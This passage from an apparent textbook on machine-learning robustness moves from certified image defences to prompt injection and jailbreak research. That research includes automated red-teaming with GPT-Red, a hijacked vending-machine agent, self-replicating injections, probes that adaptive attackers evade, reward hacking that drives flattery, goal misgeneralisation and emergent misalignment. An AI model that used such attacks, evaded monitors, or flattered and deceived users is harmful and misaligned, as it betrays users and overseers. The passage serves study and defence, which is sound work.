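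In practice the probabilities are estimates. Cohen and colleagues ran $f$ on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower bound for $p_A$, so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if $f$ gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, and $f$ has to be trained to recognise noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified under any change of length below 0.5.

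A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each to change by about three brightness levels. An attack that moves every value by eight levels has a length of 1.74, so the certificate does not cover it. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius spread evenly allows less than half a level per value.

Other methods directly certify robustness to changes limited per input value, by calculating the range of outputs the network could produce. One small CIFAR-10 network of this kind provably classifies 32.2% of test images correctly under any allowed change, and it still classifies 32.6% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.7%. Huang and colleagues observe that certified defences often either slow the model down in use or withstand actual attacks less well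 than adversarially trained networks.

### Changes the training did not include

Adversarial training makes a network more robust to the alterations in its threat model, but only some of this gain carries over to other alterations. In 2019 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained networks against several kinds of attack at once, and these networks withstood each kind less well than networks trained against that kind alone. Visible changes, such as the coloured patterns of Zimmerli and colleagues, cause the same trouble. People cope much better than networks with such patterns, and six people who classified pictures covered with them stayed above 93% accuracy even when the patterns were hard to see through. *Auto-ART* describes one response, continual adaptive robustness, in which developers keep updating a defence as new kinds of attack appear.

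Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that adversarial training helps on average across the natural corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. In dense fog, however, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. This is likely because adversarial training makes a network depend less on fine detail, which small attacks can easily overwrite, and more on broad patterns of light and dark. Noise and blur mainly damage fine detail, but fog washes out the broad patterns.

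Backgrounds are a broad pattern too, and adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on them. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows why this happens in linear regression. An attack of length $\varepsilon$ can move a linear prediction by $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean norm of the weights. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are almost equal in the training data. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature can be moved by $\varepsilon$. One that puts 0.5 on each makes nearly the same predictions but can be moved by only $0.71\varepsilon$, because the attacker has to split the attack between two features. Adversarial training therefore leads to the second model, which does badly when the spurious feature stops following the core one.

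If the limit applies to each value instead of the total length, the attacker can change both features fully at once, so sharing the weight between them brings no benefit unless the spurious feature varies on a larger scale than the other. If its scale is three times as large, a third of the weight gives the same prediction, and the attacker can move that prediction only a third as far.

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones. Ten had trained against attacks of limited total length, and ten against attacks with a limit per value. One test pasted objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or chosen at random, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random ones. Accuracy fell more than in an ordinary network for nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on length, but for only five of the ten trained with a limit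 per value. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than in an ordinary network for all ten of the first kind and six of the second. This is strong evidence that training against attacks of limited length increases reliance on backgrounds. For the limit per value, which most of the leaderboard results above use, five or six out of ten is about what chance would give.

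They also found that robust networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than standard networks did on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds and viewpoints are unusual, but not on ImageNet-C, where the backgrounds stay the same. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because less accurate models tend to lose a larger share of their accuracy under shift anyway. On Recht and colleagues' linear fit for ImageNetV2, a model with 80% ImageNet accuracy keeps 86% of it, and one with 60% keeps 77%.

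In a last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a faint red or green tint that was correlated with the class, trained ordinary networks on them, and attacked the networks on test images with the same correlation. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack. A shortcut like the tint can therefore raise robust accuracy as long as its correlation with the class holds.

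## How robust are language models and agents to hostile or unfamiliar input?

The image attacks in the previous section could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Text has no comparable limit, since inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. An attacker may not need to hide the change, because language models often read text that no person has seen.

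Threat models for text mostly specify which text the attacker may change. For example, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker rewrite one web page, email or other item that the model reads, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's request or the developer's instructions. It sometimes also limits the length or format of what the attacker writes.

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but a language model can return any text or carry out any series of actions, so researchers have to define failure for each test. If the attacker wants a file sent to an outside address, a program can check whether that happened. For harmful advice, researchers usually have a second language model judge the answers, so its errors affect the measured attack success rate.

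### Instructions from strangers

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so as to get help that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attack comes from someone else. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. It reads pages, messages and files written by strangers, and any of them may contain instructions meant to make it act against its user's request. (Many researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection. They use *direct* prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions.)

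Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page. But all the text reaches the model as one sequence, so the model follows this ranking only as reliably as it learned to in training.

Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak. It is the wrong response to a prompt injection, because the user still wants the work done. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, therefore measure three things. Let $\Phi_u$ be 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ be the same for the attacker's task. With $\tau$ for a clean run and $\tau'$ for an attacked one, the measures are

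$$\underbrace{P[\Phi_{\text{adv}}(\tau')=1]}_{\text{attack success rate}},\qquad \underbrace{P[\Phi_u(\tau')=1]}_{\text{utility under attack}},\qquad \underbrace{P[\Phi_u(\tau)=1]}_{\text{benign utility}}.$$

An agent that stops work at every suspicious sentence can have an attack success rate of zero, but its utility under attack will also be close to zero.

### What current tests show

In a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, summarises the results.

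That result is compatible with very different levels of robustness. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each independent attempt would still have an 85% chance of failing at least once in 19,000 attempts, the approximate average per model. But CAISI reports that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not consistently follow how capable the models were. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold, so attacks found on weak models are a poor test of a strong one.

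Testing against a fixed collection of attacks can also overstate a defence's robustness, as earlier sections described for images, because attackers can adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that adaptive attacks could defeat most of the published defences it examined.

Developers also publish results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Cross (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. According to a consultancy's reading of that card (Digital Applied, 2026), adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against the related model Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable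 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next release, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

These figures suggest real progress within each company's models. They do not allow a ranking of the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own attacks and scenarios. A small failure rate also matters more if an attacker can try again. With a success probability of $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

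$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model is 97.13% robust, each attack has a 2.87% chance of succeeding, and 24 independent attempts are enough for an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one, so the true number may be much higher.

An informal field test had a more reassuring result. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited anyone to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived, and the secret never leaked. If the emails were independent attempts, the success rate is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But the assistant had instructions not to reply, so the attackers learned little from their failures. By about the 500th email, it had also written in its memory that the messages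 looked like a coordinated security exercise.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, criticise many existing evaluations as small, purely simulated or limited to a few channels. Their benchmark uses a production-like setting where attacks can arrive through emails, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats.

### What an attack costs

A success rate after ten attempts is the same for a model that gives in at once and for one that gives in on the tenth try. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot the success of jailbreaks against the computation that the attacker has spent. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average number of arithmetic operations spent per request by then. The cost of reaching a 50% success rate is

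$$C_{50}=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}.$$

They compared three kinds of attack. The first and easiest puts the request into one of several ready-made templates. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request after each failure. The third, like the attacks on image classifiers, uses the target's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the target's parameters. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

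| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting by a model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after the first stage of fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after all three stages | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

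Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, $C_{50}$ rose 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects far more against attacks that use a lot of compute than against those that use little. The success rates support this, but the two $C_{50}$ ratios exaggerate the difference. Each step of the gradient attack runs the target more than a hundred times, so the compute it uses grows almost in proportion to the target's number of parameters. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, which accounts for most of the 20-fold increase even if the attack needs hardly any more steps. A template attack runs the target only once per step, and its total compute also includes a judge model of fixed size, so the total grows less with the size of the target.

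An attacker without access to a model's parameters can run the gradient attack on an open model and try the result on the target. Attacks developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The success rate soon levelled off with more computation.

More training did not always make models more robust. Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage, in which it learned to imitate example answers. Two later stages, which trained it on preferences between answers and on problems with checkable solutions, undid much of the gain. Extra safety training made Qwen3 more robust to rewritten requests but less robust to gradient attacks. The researchers attribute this to the training's use of natural-language attacks, since gradient attacks produce strings unlike anything in it. Image classifiers show the same pattern when tested on a kind of change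 that their adversarial training left out.

Larger studies also suggest that size improves robustness only with suitable training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared several types of model at different sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Size made no difference for the other types. CAISI's competition likewise showed no uniform link between capability and robustness. The compute study covers only open models of up to 8 billion parameters and attacks of up to ten steps, so its exact ratios may not hold for the largest current models.

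### Self-play with GPT-Red

People can't find enough new attacks for training, and a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn only the patterns in it. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a language model trained to attack other language models. It replaces the gradient search in adversarial training, so the attacker and the defender in the min–max objective from the previous section are both models that learn.

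Wallace and colleagues train them by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. One round runs as follows.

1. The system draws an ordinary agent task, such as finding a document or fixing a program, and chooses a defender, a place where the attacker may write and a harmful goal.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft, within a limited number of queries.
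3. Automatic checks give GPT-Red a reward of zero if its final attack breaks the threat model, for example by altering something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The system inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

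A result from an earlier academic system shows why the defender's reward includes the user's task. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) treat jailbreaking as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's loss is the defender's gain. They assume that a flat refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender must score at least zero on average, because it could always refuse. No single prompt can push its score below that average, or the attacker would switch to that prompt. Every answer at equilibrium is therefore safe. But a defender that refuses everything also gives only safe answers, so the theorem does not guarantee a useful model. Liu and colleagues therefore added harmless requests to the game and penalised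 the defender for refusing them. For agents, including the user's task in the reward also discourages refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues also found that attacks were 21.8% more diverse when the attacker trained against a defender that was still learning than when it faced a fixed one. In early experiments at OpenAI, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust to held-out attacks than those trained against a fixed one.

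GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. It competed during training against defenders other than GPT-5.6 that were being trained at the same time. After GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to generate attacks to train GPT-5.6.

### How strong is GPT-Red, and how robust is GPT-5.6?

*GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement, compares the GPT-Red model with people on a replica of the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while the human participants did so in 13%. Part of this lead comes from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the defender, though GPT-Red did better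 still. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with how unfamiliar the attacks were.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
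|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attempts in the replica of the competition | under 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | none |
| Deliberately hard attacks and scenarios kept out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |

The first figure, the one most likely to be quoted, covers attacks from the same source as the training data. For the last row, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. Faulty labels account for some of the failures in that row, but it is still a better guide than the first figure to how the model might handle an attack nobody anticipated. The perfect score on human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks against earlier models and could not adapt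 them to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark than its best production model had four months earlier, with general capabilities unaffected. Successive models differ in many ways besides their attack training, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole gain. The controlled experiment with smaller defenders makes it plausible that GPT-Red accounts for much of it.

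Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and that people may find kinds of attack it never considers. Within months, GPT-Red itself found a new kind. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure of injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files, from which they can reach other agents. This happened only in simulations, and OpenAI plans to train future models against it.

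### More attacks, weaker defence

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study of whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes a better training set. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

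| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because once a tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that it could pass by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early on. As with the 2,000 extra animal photographs, more examples from the same source do not supply the missing cases.

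The test is small. If the models were equally vulnerable and we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, a gap of at least eight tasks would still arise by chance about one time in ten. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model on all 40 tasks, so 19 out of 40 does not estimate a failure rate in ordinary use.

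The proposed remedy, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for a technique it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request.

He and colleagues, at the same three universities, had explained the reason for this check in June. Most defences examine the incoming text for signs of an attack, but the attacker controls that text and can reword it until the signs disappear. The user's request stays the same however the attacker rewrites the injection. In their tests of existing defences, the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of adaptation, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable.

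Ready-made attacks against agents trained with PIPETTE succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that repeatedly rewrote their injections, over about 250 tries, succeeded on up to four of the 40 hard tasks (10%). With so few tasks, the true rate for tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The retrained Qwen3-4B also finished 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%, so its robustness did not come from giving up on tasks. PIPETTE combines more varied attacks with a new way of checking actions, and we can't tell from these totals how much each contributed.

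Other developers have also begun to reward variety. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, reports that the process for testing Google's Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google has not published its list of techniques or said how many of them it covered. The field has no shared classification for comparing attack tools, benchmarks and defences. Without one, outsiders can learn little from a developer's count of successful attacks about how many different weaknesses it has found.

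### Does more reasoning help?

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In January 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to many attacks, without any adversarial training. The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero, but not where the rules were ambiguous. Some attacks worked by getting the model to reason less.

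Later results suggest that reasoning helps a model mainly to apply what it has already learned. McDonald and colleagues found that extra reasoning gave their image-reading models much larger gains when the part that processes images had already been through adversarial training. The most effective class of attack that GPT-Red discovered early on imitates the target's reasoning, so that the model mistakes someone else's text for its own. Wallace and colleagues ran such attacks on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, both with a high level of reasoning. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. A high level of reasoning did not protect GPT-5.1, and the attacks exploited that reasoning. PIPETTE's check is also reasoning at run time, but training has directed it at a specific question.

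### Long documents and long conversations

Inputs can also be unfamiliar to a language model without being hostile. Length is a common example, since training often contains far more short exchanges than long ones. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues took tasks that models handled well in a single message and spread the same information over several turns. Performance fell by 39% on average across 15 models, mostly because results varied more from one run to the next. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the figures are better evidence of the kind of failure than of its current size.

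Earlier material in the context can also change how a model treats later input. When Irarrázaval's assistant processed emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more suspicious of every later message, so Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. In ordinary use, the same effect could make an assistant distrust an innocent message.

Input length also affects the classifiers that developers use to monitor their models. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate, for instance, whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. It needs very little extra compute, because the model computes those activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.

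The simplest probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score and averages the scores:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n w^\top x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ the learned weights. Suppose that a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores +4 per token, that innocent text scores −0.5, and that the probe raises an alarm above zero. In an input of 100 tokens the average is +1.75, and the alarm sounds. In an input of 10,000 tokens the same passage gives an average of −0.48, and the probe misses it.

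Kramár and colleagues' new designs use the highest score instead, for example by averaging scores over every stretch of ten tokens and taking the maximum. Long surrounding text then no longer dilutes a harmful passage's score. But taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long innocent documents, which have more stretches that could look harmful by accident. If each position had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of looking harmful, about 10% of innocent documents with 10,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm. Probes that weighted tokens by apparent importance raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and the new designs reduced this problem.

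Training on long inputs directly would have required more than ten times the resources for similar results. Google DeepMind instead combined the new probe designs with more varied short training data, and has deployed probes of this kind with Gemini. The team also tested a two-step system that passes an input to a language model when the probe is unsure. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The new methods only partly solved the problems posed by many-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

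## Can a model learn the wrong goal the way it learns the wrong feature?

An agent can do something its developer never intended, even if it withstands every prompt injection, because training rewarded the wrong behaviour or rewarded the right behaviour in too few situations. Language models can pick up such shortcuts when they classify text, score other models' answers, or act as agents.

### Word overlap and sentence patterns

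MultiNLI contains another shortcut besides negation words. A hypothesis built from the premise's own words usually follows from the premise. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen wrote pairs for which that rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, wrongly accepted most of these hypotheses. When the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, the models mostly stopped making the mistake.

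Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked in newer models for a subtler shortcut, a link between a subject area and a sentence pattern (a sequence of parts of speech). A model should answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?", but they found that it may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

To control the cause, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 factual statements in which each subject area had its own pattern. They then reworded the statements using either the area's usual pattern or another area's. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

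| Wording | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same type | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

With the usual pattern, antonyms lowered scores no more than synonyms did, even though antonyms changed the meaning. A borrowed pattern lowered scores by 54 points, even though the statement still linked the same two things. The model with 1 billion parameters lost 51 points, so size did not help. Scores were low with random words, which shows that the models still used the words to some extent.

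The evidence from models already in use is weaker. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for others. But Shaib and colleagues did not know what GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it. A model will tend to do worse on rewordings of prompts it has already failed, whatever the reason. The study also did not test any reasoning models.

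### When the judge takes the shortcut

To train a chatbot, developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model $r$ that should give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual loss is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected}))}\big),$$

which is the log loss from earlier sections with the difference in scores as the margin. If people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a reward model that measures only length can already cut this loss from 0.693 to 0.611.

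In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that training a chatbot to maximise only the length of its answers produced most of the improvement gained from a full reward model. That same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. People sometimes did too, so some of this bias comes from the labels.

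Training a chatbot against such a reward model magnifies its faults, because the training searches for whatever scores highly. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 flatters the user, that the reward model overrates flattery by $5\beta$, and that all answers would otherwise score the same. After training, 13% of answers flatter the user. If the reward model overrates flattery by $10\beta$, the share is 96%. A fault in the reward model can therefore dominate the chatbot's behaviour even if a test on ordinary answers would probably miss it.

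Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

### The coin at the end of the level

In those cases the reward was wrong, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they tested it with the coin in random places, the agent still got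 past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent after the shift but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. An agent that died at the first monster would show a capability failure instead. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the game: that an agent pursuing some goal produced it, or that a fixed rule for reacting to the surroundings did. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and

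$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

This test worked in a small grid world, but it takes too much computation for larger environments.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that only moved right, with random jumps, and got the coin by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

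In the training levels, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

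Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys, including ones it could not use.

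### How much variation removes the fault?

The coin was at the end of all 100,000 training levels, so training could not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication, an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

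*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of such levels can fail to correct an agent. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute then loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If training can stop at any agent whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can stop at this one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a related result for training environments that are ambiguous between two goals. Both results show only that training can produce the wrong goal.

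Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to minimise the worst-case regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return on a level $k$:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_k\;\big[V^*(k)-V_\pi(k)\big].$$

This is the worst-case formula from the first section with regret as the loss. In a maze where a mouse must find cheese, a policy that always goes to the top left corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a large regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary that picks the training mazes with the highest regret will therefore pick those with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they are. Maximising the worst-case return would not work as well, because the adversary could pick mazes that no policy can solve. The paper proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any distribution over the levels considered.

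In their experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of the training levels to be informative in two games and 1% in a third. Regret-based training usually needed fewer, and in the corner maze every version of it worked with 1%. But in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of regret were poor. Regret-based training also needs a correct reward in the informative levels and some way to find them. When the training levels included no informative ones, it failed unless the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

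Armstrong and colleagues started with no rewarded levels that showed which goal was intended. Their proprietary method used unrewarded play in the new levels to produce two candidate goals, and a person chose between them. The resulting agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, or 65.42% when no one chose and it pursued an average of both goals. As with the photographs whose labels could name animals or landscapes, someone had to supply the missing information from outside the training data.

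### From insecure code to a malicious assistant

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can leave a similar ambiguity. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

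The training examples fit at least two kinds of assistant: one that writes insecure code, and one that would also harm its user in other ways. A control experiment supports the second reading. When the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, training on the same answers produced almost no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The broad misalignment therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant.

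Fine-tuning examples need not be harmful to make a model misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became misaligned. Fine-tuning it to express popular tastes did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the model associates the odd answers with bad intent, but this does not fully explain why it would make that association.

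### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to ask for the unwanted trait during training. They put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, fine-tune as usual, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the same idea independently in *Inoculation Prompting*, using a name that Tan had suggested. Both papers were published in October 2025.

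A toy model with two parameters shows how this could work. Let the log odds that the language model shows the trait be $b+cs$, where $s$ is 1 with the instruction and 0 without it. Before fine-tuning, let $b=-4$ and $c=5$, so the trait appears 73% of the time with the instruction and 2% of the time without it. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log odds on the training examples to 3, a probability of 95%. If the training examples omit the instruction, $b$ has to rise by 7, and the trait then appears 95% of the time even without the instruction. If they include it, the log odds have to rise by only 2. Since $b$ and $c$ receive equal gradients, each rises by 1, and the trait then appears 95% of the time with the instruction but only 5% of the time without it.

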